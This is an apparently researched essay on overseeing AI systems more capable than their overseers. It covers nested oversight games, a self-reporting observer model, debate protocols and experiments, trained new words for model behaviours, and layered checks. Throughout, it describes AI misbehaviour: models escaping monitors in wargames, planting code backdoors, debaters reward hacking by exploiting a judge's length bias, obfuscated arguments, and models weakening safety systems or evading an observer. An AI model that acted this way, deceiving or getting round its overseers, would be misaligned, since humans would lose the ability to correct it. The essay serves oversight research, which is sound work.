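
| Game | What happens | Who gains from greater ability | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify one hidden enemy | Both, but Guards more | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge picks between two debaters' answers | Guards | 51.7% |
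| Backdoor Code | A Guard inspects a program for a hidden fault | Both, but Houdinis more | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping in a simulated story | Guards | 9.4% |

The rates generally fall further as the gap widens. Debate is only an apparent exception. Its 51.7% is hardly better than having no oversight, since a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

To see when extra links help, suppose that both ratings rise point for point with general ability, and that a Guard has a 600-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The target is 1,000 points more able than the first Guard. With *n* links, each Guard faces a Houdini 1,000/*n* points more able than itself. If each link succeeds with probability *p*, the whole chain succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ.

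| Links | Guard's lead at each link | Each link succeeds | Whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 100 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 62% |
| 10 | 500 | 95% | 58% |

Splitting the gap greatly raises the chance of success at first, but eventually each new link lowers it. If the Guard had no advantage at equal ability, even the first split would reduce it. With a gap of 400 points, for example, one link would succeed 9% of the time and two links 6%. A chain can therefore only extend an advantage that overseers already have.

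Even a good chain may have to work repeatedly, because developers keep building stronger systems. Under a formula from Engels and colleagues, if each attempt has a 5% chance of failing and a single failure means losing control for good, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 14 attempts.

These estimates are based on simple games. The researchers told the Houdinis to deceive, and in Wargames a third model decided whether the AI had escaped. Engels and colleagues also treat the links as independent, though they acknowledge that real links may not be. For machine-only concepts, the biggest problem is probably the single rating, which averages over many games. A Guard that lacks one concept could have a high rating and still lose every game that depends on that concept.

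### Asking a model about itself

A system has every concept it uses, so it might be the best explainer of its own behaviour. But simply asking it does not work well, because standard training rewards a model for accurate statements about the world, not about itself. Transluce, an AI research organisation, has tried to train models to describe themselves accurately (*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight*, 2026).

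The researchers added a second role, the observer, to Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model. The observer uses the same weights as the ordinary assistant, so it can draw on everything the assistant computed during a conversation. The assistant does not see the observer's questions or answers.

The first of two training stages used about 50,000 questions with known answers. In half of them, the observer saw a user's prompt and had to predict something about the assistant's reply. The researchers sampled five replies to each prompt, and another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote a question and answer based on them. In the other half, the assistant had followed a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the observer had to explain the reply without seeing the instruction.

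In the second stage, the researchers let the observer reason before answering and rewarded it for accurate predictions. For some questions, they edited prompts using the method from CHIVE, and the observer estimated how often the assistant would behave in a certain way after the edit. If the observer estimated 60% and the assistant behaved that way in 80% of samples, the error was (0.6 − 0.8)² = 0.04. A plausible explanation that led to a wrong prediction would therefore earn a lower reward than one that led to an accurate prediction.

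The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of behaviour it had not been trained to detect, including flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on programming tasks. The scores are average AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Similar training, with the assistant reporting on itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| A more capable model reading the conversation | 0.828 |
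| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the untrained assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger models trained on the observer's data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The last row suggests that sharing the assistant's weights matters a lot, because the two larger models learned from the same data and did much worse. However, the training may have suited those two models badly, since both also scored well below the more capable model that had no such training. On questions about what the assistant would say next, the observer was right 63% of the time and the activation oracle 71%. The observer got its best overall score when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it scored 0.823, about the same as the more capable model that only read the conversation.

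In one test, the assistant had to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes, and the observer had to predict whether the estimate would shift if a donation to a good cause depended on it. Although nobody knows the true number, the researchers could check the observer's prediction by asking the assistant many times, with and without the donation, and comparing the answers. They could presumably use the same method to check predictions about behaviour that depends on a concept only machines grasp.

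But a person or an AI model has to be able to judge the behaviour. Comparing two sets of estimates is easy, while deciding whether a programming assistant has cheated is much harder. For the cheating test, GPT-5.5 rated how suspicious each attempt looked, then confirmed 20 cases in a second check. In another test, other AI models decided which replies counted as lies. If the assistant did harm that neither people nor these models could recognise, nobody could label the harmful examples, so the observer could never be rewarded for reporting them.

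Behaviour also cannot confirm every statement about a concept. Suppose the observer said that the assistant had chosen a molecule because of a property unknown to chemistry. People could test this only if it implied a testable prediction, such as that the assistant would reject the molecule after a particular change. If the prediction came true, it would show that the observer predicts the assistant well, but the observer's description of the property might still be wrong. The researchers leave open whether the observer reads the assistant's internal state or has just learned a good model of its behaviour.

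The researchers tested only one model, asked only questions with a fixed set of answers, and did not try assistants that had been given hidden goals. They also found that training the observer changed the assistant. The assistant's score when asked directly about its own behaviour rose from 0.776 to 0.892, and they do not know why. An assistant with bad aims might likewise corrupt its observer. They therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade the observer. An explainer that shares weights with a system has unusually good access to it but is far less independent of it.

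### Two systems before a weaker judge

Debate is meant to secure independence by giving a second system a reason to disagree with the first. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers before a weaker judge, either a person or another model. Training rewards the side the judge chooses, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

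Suppose Alice claims to know the total of 1,048,576 numbers, and the judge has time to look at only one of them. Alice states the totals of the first and second halves, and the judge checks that they add up to her claim. Bob says which half's total is wrong, Alice splits that half in two, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks it against Alice's claim. Because two true totals can't add up to a false one, Bob can always lead the judge to a number Alice misstated if her original total was false, but not if all her claims were true.

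A judge with limited time who hears a single argument can settle problems in the class NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof short enough to check. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge, hearing two debaters who play perfectly, can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. PSPACE includes questions about who would win certain games if both sides played perfectly, for which nobody knows a short proof.

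Perfect play is a strong assumption, because Bob had to be able to add up all the numbers himself to know which half was wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) addresses what happens when a debater can't check the parts of an argument this way. A dishonest debater can then break an easy question into parts that are too hard for either side to solve. Beth Barnes described this problem, called obfuscated arguments, in 2020 after it arose naturally in experiments.

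Suppose Alice claims in a debate that a 600-digit number is prime. Bob can run a quick test that shows it isn't but doesn't reveal a factor. Alice divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater can tell which, because nobody knows a practical way to factor such a number. If Bob has to attack one range, he will probably pick a wrong one and lose. In this case he could show the judge his test, but often he will have no such evidence. The judge cannot take Bob's word that there is an error somewhere, because Bob could say that about any long argument.

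Brown-Cohen and colleagues give Bob an easier job. Alice, now called the prover, still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob, the estimator, only assigns a probability to each part. Alice then picks a part, says whether Bob's figure is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Bob could give each of the 100 ranges a 99% chance of containing no factor. Alice cannot show that any of these figures is unreasonable, since she doesn't know where the factor is either. But with 100 claims at 99% each, one could easily be false, so Bob's figures do not support her conclusion.

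They prove that an honest Bob wins on average against a dishonest Alice, using computation comparable to hers. An honest Alice wins if she can find a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts. An argument built on 100 claims is stable if it would still hold with any 60 of them, but not if it needs all 100. They compare this to a programmer who backs up a piece of code with many tests, so that trust in the code does not depend on any single test.

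The method rejects true claims if nobody can find a stable argument for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method cannot distinguish true claims from false ones when both rest on unstable arguments. A chain of explainers is a rather unstable argument if its conclusion depends on every link. The first version of the team's main theorem contained an error, which three members fixed by changing the definition of stability.

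### What happened when researchers tried debate

The proofs assume skilful debaters and a judge who answers the final question correctly, so experiments are needed to find out whether debate helps real judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work and reports that short debates did not help in the first experiments, in 2022. Debate did better in 2023 and 2024, when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge could not see. When the judge could see everything, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Quoting a hidden text is an easy way to help someone, so the successes are weak evidence that debate helps when the judge lacks the relevant concepts.

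Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people and a range of AI judges. Each judge chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technical development, saw two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate it, and then chose again. People's accuracy rose from 41.3%, which is worse than guessing, to 57.6%, which is only a little better. When a single adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy barely changed, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. A weighted vote among several people did best, rising from 45.8% to 65.3%.

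AI judges gave less consistent results. In one setting, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% after the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. None of the tested ways of combining AI judges significantly improved a group's accuracy. This matters for chains of explainers because every judge after the first link would be at least partly an AI system.

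In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming task or a visual puzzle, and a critic said whether it agreed. Hearing from the critic as well as the proposer improved the judge's verdicts by 7 to 16 points on a 100-point scale in three of five model pairings, and made no difference in the other two. In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of taking them on trust. Neither condition held in the other pairings, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition alone would be enough.

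In one successful pairing, the judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles alone, while the debaters could solve 62.5%. The critic could point to a specific place where the proposed answer failed, so the judge did not need to find the solution itself. Further rounds of rebuttal after the first critique made no measurable difference.

Debate may be more useful for training models than for judging finished ones. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems using verdicts from a weaker judge model. When the solver argued alone, it soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose as its accuracy fell. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, rewarded for convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. The judge then stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy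 was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, while training on known correct answers reached 77.3%. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critic and training on known answers.

This success depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will usually learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. But a word limit also leaves less room to explain a subtle mistake, and an unfamiliar concept would probably need more explanation than most.

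### When the judge cannot grasp the dispute

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute without grasping the concept behind it. Suppose two systems disagree about whether one of AlphaZero's queen sacrifices works. The judge can ask each system for its best moves, follow the line of play they disagree about, and see which player is winning at the end. If it is the player who gave up the queen, the judge has evidence that the sacrifice works, even without knowing why. The judge only needs to be able to assess the final position.

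Two systems could argue about a new drug in the same way. If one predicts that the drug will damage the liver within a week and the other denies this, people can run an animal test. But if the predicted harm would take 20 years to appear, or affects something that nobody knows how to measure, the debate ends in a question that the judge cannot answer. The theory does not solve this problem, because Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent human judgement as a source of answers available during the debate, and their guarantee is relative to those answers. If people are wrong about the final question, the debate can produce the wrong result even when both systems argue perfectly.

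How useful debate remains therefore depends on why the judge is struggling. Debate works best for an unsurveyable computation, because the debaters only have to pick out a step that matters, which the judge can then check. For an unlearned concept, the debaters could also try to teach the judge. For a closed concept, they can argue only about its consequences in human terms.

An AI can evidently learn to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones without being able to explain the difference to a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to judge solutions, and it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded the critic for convincing the weaker judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or its verdicts too noisy.

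A judge that cannot check a disputed claim has to take the arguments on trust, and a plausible explanation can sway it even when the answer is wrong. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 AI judges and found that adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer made them reject it about 13 percentage points less often on average. Explanations written to persuade misled the judges no more than plain ones did, so a sincerely mistaken explainer could mislead a judge as badly as one that is trying to win.

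AI judges also seem to overlook faults in work at the limit of their ability. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) used AI judges to flag solutions to science problems that reached the right answer by a shortcut. The judges missed shortcuts in problems that were too hard for them, so most of their remaining errors were misses rather than false alarms. An overseer who relied on such a judge would therefore get the fewest warnings on problems where the system was furthest ahead of the judge.

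The way an argument is presented can also sway people. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in detective stories. When one side used a manipulative style of argument, verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether or not it was right. The study used only debates in which the style had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates. But training debaters to win also selects for arguments that sway the judge, and does so over far more attempts.

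### Explainers with the same blind spots

Training an explainer on people's approval rewards it for explanations that seem clear and convincing. It is rewarded for accuracy only to the extent that people can detect it, and with a machine-only concept they often can't. The observer avoids part of this problem because its reward depends on the assistant's behaviour. An explainer with aims of its own might also mislead people deliberately.

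Using several explainers would help more if they made different mistakes. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge and debaters had similar designs and training data, a similarity that people may not share with a superhuman system they oversee. AI explainers, though, are likely to be similar to each other and to the systems they explain, because companies train models on much of the same text and use one model's output to train or test another. If a danger is missing from the shared text, every model in the chain may miss it. *SLMJury* suggests choosing judges whose errors differ, but notes that this requires knowing which cases each judge gets wrong. People know this only for cases where they already have the answer.

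The dependence can also become circular. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. The reviewers describe how a model already in use inside a company could weaken the company's safety systems. The model might do this intentionally, or staff might rely on it too much and let their own checks decline. A later model could then exploit the weakness, even if the first had done no serious harm.

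Suppose model A writes the software that monitors model B, and B later tests A's successor. If A cannot detect a certain danger, its software may not check for it, so B could pass even if it cannot detect the danger either. B could then approve the successor without checking for that danger. The company would have two favourable results, but both would depend on A's inability to detect the danger. Treating them as independent checks, each right 95% of the time, would badly overstate the evidence.

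A company could reduce this risk by planting a fault in a model, hiding the details from every system that helped build the overseers, and checking whether the chain of overseers reports the fault. Passing this kind of test would be weaker evidence than failing it, because people cannot deliberately plant a fault that depends on a concept they do not have.

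## Can notation, vocabulary and tools extend what people grasp?

Overseers could judge more for themselves if they learned some of the concepts they lack. People have extended their thinking many times by inventing notation, tools and words, and researchers have started trying to do the same with the concepts inside AI systems.

### Moving work onto the page

Suppose someone wants to multiply 23 by 16. In Roman numerals that is XXIII times XVI, and one way to do it is to multiply every symbol in the first number by every symbol in the second. This takes 15 small products. Each X in XXIII turns XVI into CLX, each I leaves it as XVI, and the results together contain

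CC LL XXXXX VVV III.

The person then trades two Vs for an X, five Xs for an L and two Ls for a C, which leaves CCCLXVIII, or 368. In positional numerals, the same person writes

23 × 6 = 138
23 × 10 = 230
138 + 230 = 368.

This takes only four products of single digits. The 1 in 16 stands for ten, but the person can multiply by 1 and write the answer one place further left. A digit's position shows its size, so the person doesn't have to keep track of the size separately. Roman numerals use different symbols for different sizes, so the person has to remember that X times L is D but V times L is CCL. The difference grows quickly. Multiplying 888 by itself takes 9 small products in positional numerals and 144 in Roman ones.

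Writing on paper helps in both systems, because nobody has to remember 138 while working out 230. Positional notation also removes some of the steps. In a 1979 lecture published as *Notation as a Tool of Thought* (1980), the computer scientist Kenneth Iverson quoted the philosopher A. N. Whitehead, who wrote that by relieving the brain of unnecessary work "a good notation sets it free to concentrate on more advanced problems".

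Iverson wanted a notation to make problems easy to express, hide detail, need few symbols and rules, and allow formal proofs. He also wanted it to suggest new results. To add the numbers from 1 to 5, for example, he draws them as rows of a triangle and puts an upside-down copy beside it. Every row now has six items, so the total is half of 5 × 6, or 15. The same picture works for any *n*:

1 + 2 + … + *n* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2.

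Anyone can now add the first million whole numbers with one multiplication and one division. This works only because the numbers follow a pattern, and no notation could do the same for a million unrelated numbers.

Iverson also wanted computers to run the notation, so that people could test ideas written in it. An overseer with such a notation could write down a proposed mechanism, run it, and compare the results with what the network does.

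A notation is of little use without tools for writing it and people trained to use it. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the engineer Douglas Engelbart treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system, and proposed to improve all of it. To illustrate how symbols help, he described a shepherd with 27 sheep, who can remember one number instead of what each sheep looks like. To see what worse tools would do, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower, less precise and more tiring, and he argued that a civilisation with only such pencils would have kept different records and reasoned less on paper. His claim about civilisation is plausible but speculative, because the experiment showed only that writing got harder.

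Engelbart also held that people learn in small steps, each depending on earlier ones. People can then learn a large idea once somebody finds a series of steps that leads to it.

### Tools that change how people think

People can use a computer to get an answer or to change how they think. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) calls the first cognitive outsourcing and the second cognitive transformation. A Go player who asks a program for the best move is outsourcing. If the player studies the program's moves and starts to see the board differently, that is transformation, and the new way of seeing remains when the program is switched off.

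Their main example is a tool for designing fonts. A picture of a letter 64 pixels wide and 64 high contains 4,096 numbers, but a neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts can produce one from just 40. To make a tool for bold type, the user picks some bold fonts and some ordinary ones, and the computer calculates

*b* = (average of the bold fonts' 40 numbers) − (average of the ordinary fonts' 40 numbers).

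Adding a little of *b* to any font's 40 numbers makes that font bolder. Researchers use the same kind of subtraction to build probes for deception.

The network had learned some of the rules that professional designers follow. For example, thickening every line of a capital A soon fills in the space at the top, so the tool lowers the crossbar to keep it open. But the tool does not display this rule, and Carter and Nielsen concede that it would be better if it did. Someone can move the slider for years without noticing the rule, while a user who can sketch the bold A before moving the slider has understood something about it.

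A tool can also teach people something false. Carter and Nielsen describe face-editing models in which adding a smile also made faces look more feminine, because women in the training pictures were smiling more often than men. A user might come to think of smiling and femininity as one quality, and separating them took a careful audit.

They expect the best new representations to look strange at first. In 1948 Richard Feynman baffled an audience of physicists with his diagrams of how light and matter interact. The same physicists easily followed Julian Schwinger, who used conventional algebra for the same theory. The two approaches are mathematically equivalent, but physicists later found the diagrams more powerful. So even when a concept baffles the best experts in a field, that is only weak evidence that people cannot grasp it.

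### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will not understand AI with the words they already have, and should coin new ones for the concepts they find in machines. A successful word is neither too exact, like a word for the precise arrangement of the chairs at one table, nor too vague, like "thing". In their view, a complete account of a network's mechanism is too exact, while a record of its inputs and outputs is closer to "thing".

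New words also combine with old ones. English speakers who know "house" can understand "houseboat" and "courthouse". Similarly, overseers who had a word for a machine concept could ask what happens when the concept is absent or occurs alongside deception.

One objection to coining new words is that people can describe a new concept in a sentence or paragraph using existing ones. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any concept may have such a description, but they expect it to be too cumbersome for regular use, as if people had to describe a house every time they wanted to mention one. Cammarata's neuron for the righteousness of a good bargain gives the objection some support, since a single sentence made the concept clear. A word for it would become useful only if people had to mention it often.

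Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as larger models come to share people's concepts. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman machines will by definition do things people do not know how to do. But a lasting gap in ability need not be a gap in concepts, as early chess engines showed.

They also concede that people can refer to something without understanding it. Astronomers talk about dark matter without knowing what it is, and people would at first use a new word for a machine concept in the same way.

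### Teaching a model a new word

In October 2025, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested a way of making such words. A language model begins by converting each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers created new embeddings for Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model from Google, as follows:

1. Add a new token to the model's vocabulary, and start it with the embedding of an unrelated word, such as "accurate".
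2. Take 700 questions and add a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new token in place of the adjective. For each question, have a stronger model write three replies that show the concept, such as replies one sentence long.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model is more likely to give replies like these. Leave every other number in the model unchanged.
4. Ask the model what the new word means.
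5. Put its description into a prompt in place of the word, and measure whether the replies change in the same way. The researchers call this plug-in evaluation.

In its simplest form, the third step looks for the embedding *e* that minimises

*L*(*e*) = average of −log *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*),

where *x* is a request containing the new word, *y* is an example reply, and *p* is the probability that the model gives to that reply. The researchers got better results from a version that also compares each example with the model's ordinary reply. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the word can only bring out something the model was already able to do.

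They tried this with seven simple concepts. The scores show how much of the gap between the model's ordinary replies and the training examples each method closed:

score = (result − ordinary replies) / (training examples − ordinary replies).

| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long replies | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short replies | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence replies | 98% | 98% | 86% |
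| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal to answer | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long replies. The long descriptions came from a twelve-question interview with the model, which a stronger model condensed into a prompt. These descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the words, which is surprising because nobody had trained the model to describe the words.

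However, a description can produce the right behaviour without being accurate. The description for wrong answers scored 127%, meaning it made the replies worse than the examples did. Its instructions were to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with a single random word or a string of characters. A reader would expect gibberish and might not recognise a fluent, confident mistake as the same concept.

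Some of the synonyms seem to reflect where training started instead of what the model learned. The word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and the model listed "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" as its synonyms. None of these closed more than 5% of the gap.

### Words that only machines understand

One of the synonyms for the one-sentence word was "lack". When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap. The word also cut the median reply of a different Google model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Because people would not connect "lack" with brevity, it is a machine-only synonym.

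The researchers themselves judged "lack" to be unrelated, but some readers might guess that "a lack answer" is one with something missing. Another of their examples, "unrivaled" as a word for flattery, is not very mysterious either. "Lack" also worked on a second model, which suggests that it is more than a quirk of one network, but the two models come from the same company and may have learned it from similar data.

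If such words are common, an overseer cannot rely on plug-in evaluation alone. Researchers would also have to test the descriptions on human readers, for example by asking them to pick out which new replies show the concept.

All seven concepts were also familiar to people, so the researchers could easily see when a description was wrong. They came closer to a machine-only concept with a word for replies to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than to Gemma's usual reply. People have no good idea what raises this probability. With the new word, Gemma produced such replies 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead. When the researchers asked for replies that were also short and full of numbers, the new words again did better, with a combined score of 0.48 against 0.39. The researchers could therefore ask for a quality that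 they could not recognise themselves, which gave them some control over the model without helping them grasp the concept.

### The model as a teacher

People usually learn a difficult concept by asking questions, making mistakes and being corrected, not from a word and a definition alone. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people learn about large language models (LLMs) in this way, with the model as the teacher. In agentic interpretability, the model holds a long conversation with its user, keeps track of what the user knows and misunderstands, and offers help without waiting for the right question.

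Their examples are hypothetical. In one, a talking version of AlphaZero tutors a chess player who understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term plans. It names one of its own concepts "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond what the player can do alone, and explains the idea a little at a time. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had only puzzles and continuations, and could not ask what a group of puzzles had in common.

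Kim and colleagues suggest testing the player on new cases. The player guesses whether the machine's concept applies to positions they have not seen, and the score is the share of correct guesses. This tests grasp directly, but it requires a way to find out whether the concept does apply to each position. Where that is impossible, researchers would have to measure something less direct, such as whether the player wins more games.

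Conversation makes the method hard to evaluate because pupils ask different questions, so no two runs are quite alike. Experiments with people are also slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models as stand-in pupils during development, but a model may learn a concept from a phrase that means nothing to a person, as the example of "lack" shows.

The model, as teacher, may also be unable to explain what it does. Kim and colleagues compare models to native speakers who use grammar perfectly but cannot state its rules. They hope the pupil and the model could work out the rules together, with the pupil suggesting test cases and the model responding to them.

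They acknowledge that the method is poorly suited to a model that deceives its users, and recommend other kinds of interpretability for high-stakes safety work. One possible remedy is "open-model surgery", their term for changing the model's activations during the conversation and asking it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with changes it did not control. Nobody has shown that this would expose a model that is good at deception.

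### What Go players learned

The best evidence that people can learn from superhuman systems on a large scale is the improvement in professional Go after AlphaGo. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used the program KataGo to judge professional players' moves. They found that the quality of the moves changed little between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply.

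Shin and colleagues found three signs that memorising the programs' moves did not fully explain the players' improvement. Around 60% of the players' moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these moves improved too. Players also improved between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had departed from every earlier game by move 21, which left no known sequence to follow. They also got better at answering an opponent who had just left KataGo's preferred line.

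The study also looked at the first move in each game that led to a sequence nobody had played before. Before the programs appeared, these moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves on the study's quality index. Afterwards they scored about 0.09 points lower. New moves almost caught up with other moves but did not overtake them, although Bau Lab's summary of the study suggests they did.

These findings make it likely that players learned something general, but it may not have been a new concept. The programs also gave players an opponent that was always available and immediate feedback on every mistake, and either could have improved skills they already had. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what individual players studied and test them on particular ideas.

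### Slow pupils, fast models

Go was also easy to keep up with because its rules do not change, so a lesson from one program is still useful when a stronger one replaces it. Companies often release a language model's successor within months, and the new model may have different concepts. Deep changes in human thinking can take far longer. *Language as an intellectual tool* (1991) reports that Leonardo of Pisa taught people in 1202 to treat a debt as a negative asset, but another 400 years passed before anyone drew negative and positive numbers on a single scale. People today learn faster with better schools and tools, but to keep up with new models they would have to make such changes hundreds of times faster than people did then.

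The number of concepts may be an even bigger obstacle than the speed of learning. If a model had 20,000 unfamiliar concepts, an expert who mastered one every working day would need about 80 years to learn them all. Overseers would have to choose which ones to study, but it is hard to judge a concept's importance before grasping it.

Some concepts may be accessible only to a few specialists, as AlphaZero's may be to the strongest chess players, and everyone else would have to rely on them. Relying on several specialists is still better than relying on a single AI explainer, because they can test one another and don't necessarily share the model's blind spots. But they would probably work for the company that built the model, since few others would have the access or the time.

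Learners may also believe they have grasped a concept when they haven't. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices, such as zips and flush toilets. Participants rated their understanding lower after trying to write a step-by-step explanation of how each device worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A patient, fluent tutor could easily make the illusion worse, because a pupil may mistake following every sentence of an explanation for understanding the concept. Overseers should therefore give little weight to a colleague's feeling of having understood a model, and more to how well that colleague predicts new cases.

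The choice of cases also matters. Suppose a model rejects 100 chemicals because of a property unknown to chemists, and 90 of them also happen to be large molecules. If the model teaches with those 90, a pupil may learn to reject large molecules, pass every quiz the model sets, and miss the other ten. This can happen even if the model is honest, since the 90 may be the clearest examples. Overseers can guard against this by choosing test cases at random and checking the pupil's answers against the model's decisions. A random test of 50 of the rejected chemicals would include about five of the ten the pupil had not learned to recognise.

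### Which concepts come within reach

New words, tools and teaching can help people most with concepts they have not yet learned. Someone who has grasped a concept can use it to write a better specification, spot a misleading explanation or judge a debate.

Notation, vocabulary and tools help people grasp an unsurveyable computation only if somebody finds a pattern that shortens it. Iverson's triangle took one clever picture, but nobody knows how many such pictures a large network would require, or whether they exist.

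Naming a closed concept does not let people grasp it. A trained word could still let them ask a model for more or less of the concept, as the researchers did with replies to which Gemini assigned a higher probability. People would not understand the word, so they would have to learn from the results when to use it, which is possible only where they can tell good results from bad ones.

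## Can several partial checks replace understanding?

Every method of overseeing a system without fully understanding it misses something. An overseer could combine several methods, hoping that one catches what another misses, or could refuse to rely on any work that people cannot follow.

### Interpretability as one layer among several

In 2025 Neel Nanda gave up the view that interpretability is a realistic way to detect deception with high reliability. The argument for that view is that a deceptive model can give whatever answers people want to hear, but faking its internal computation should be much harder.

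Nanda thinks this argument is stricter about tests of behaviour than about interpretability. The tools for reading activations also miss things, and nobody has the correct answers needed to measure how much. A model may contain a long tail of odd rules and special cases that researchers never explain. He is more hopeful about finding evidence of deception than about proving its absence, because researchers who find nothing cannot tell whether they have looked at enough of the model. He does not claim much confidence in this forecast, since he cannot predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

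Nanda still wants interpretability as one layer of defence. A probe that takes little compute could watch every reply and trigger a slower check, such as a language model that reads the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Researchers could also change a model's activations so that it no longer detects when it is being tested, which would make tests of behaviour more informative. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself "a big convert to probes". Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, sums up Nanda's position as saying that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time should help people get by, as long as other techniques cover the rest.

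Those two 90% figures describe different problems. If a tool misses a concept one time in ten by chance, running it again will usually reveal the concept. Repeating the check doesn't help when a tenth of concepts are ones the tool can never detect, and machine-only concepts are more likely to be among them.

Some critics reply that interpretability is more than one layer among several. If a safe model and a dangerous one would behave identically in every test people can run, adding more such tests won't tell them apart. Companies also train their public models heavily to seem friendly, so these models' self-reports may be less informative than those in research experiments. This is a good reason to include at least one check that looks inside the model, but it does not make that check reliable, which was Nanda's point.

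Others argue that partial understanding could be enough if people ran only the part they understood. If researchers could explain 99.9% of a model and build a new one from the explanation, any deception in the other 0.1% would be left behind. Nanda replies that a reconstruction can carry over things nobody noticed, and that many rules that make sense individually may combine into something unexpected. Researchers are also far from 99.9%. Existing explanations are about small pieces of a model, and one critic estimated that they cover at most 20–50% of those pieces.

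Reading a model's reasoning is one of the most useful checks, but future models might reason in a form that people cannot read. Some researchers therefore assume that they cannot read the reasoning, and look for safeguards that depend on what the model is unable to do.

### Independent and shared failures

Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. Three mediocre checks seem to be enough for this. If each misses 10% of failures, and they miss them independently, all three miss

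0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or 0.1% of failures.

Now suppose that 5% of failures defeat all three checks for a common reason. Each check still misses 10% overall, so testing them one at a time gives the same results as before. But together they miss at least 5%, because none of them can catch those failures. Each check misses one in 19 of the remaining failures, so the total is

0.05 + 0.95 × (1/19)³ ≈ 0.0501.

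| Number of checks | Failures missed if checks are independent | Failures missed if 5% defeat every check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |

Three checks that share a weakness miss about 50 times as many failures as three independent ones. Adding more checks with the same weakness hardly helps, as with AI judges that share their errors.

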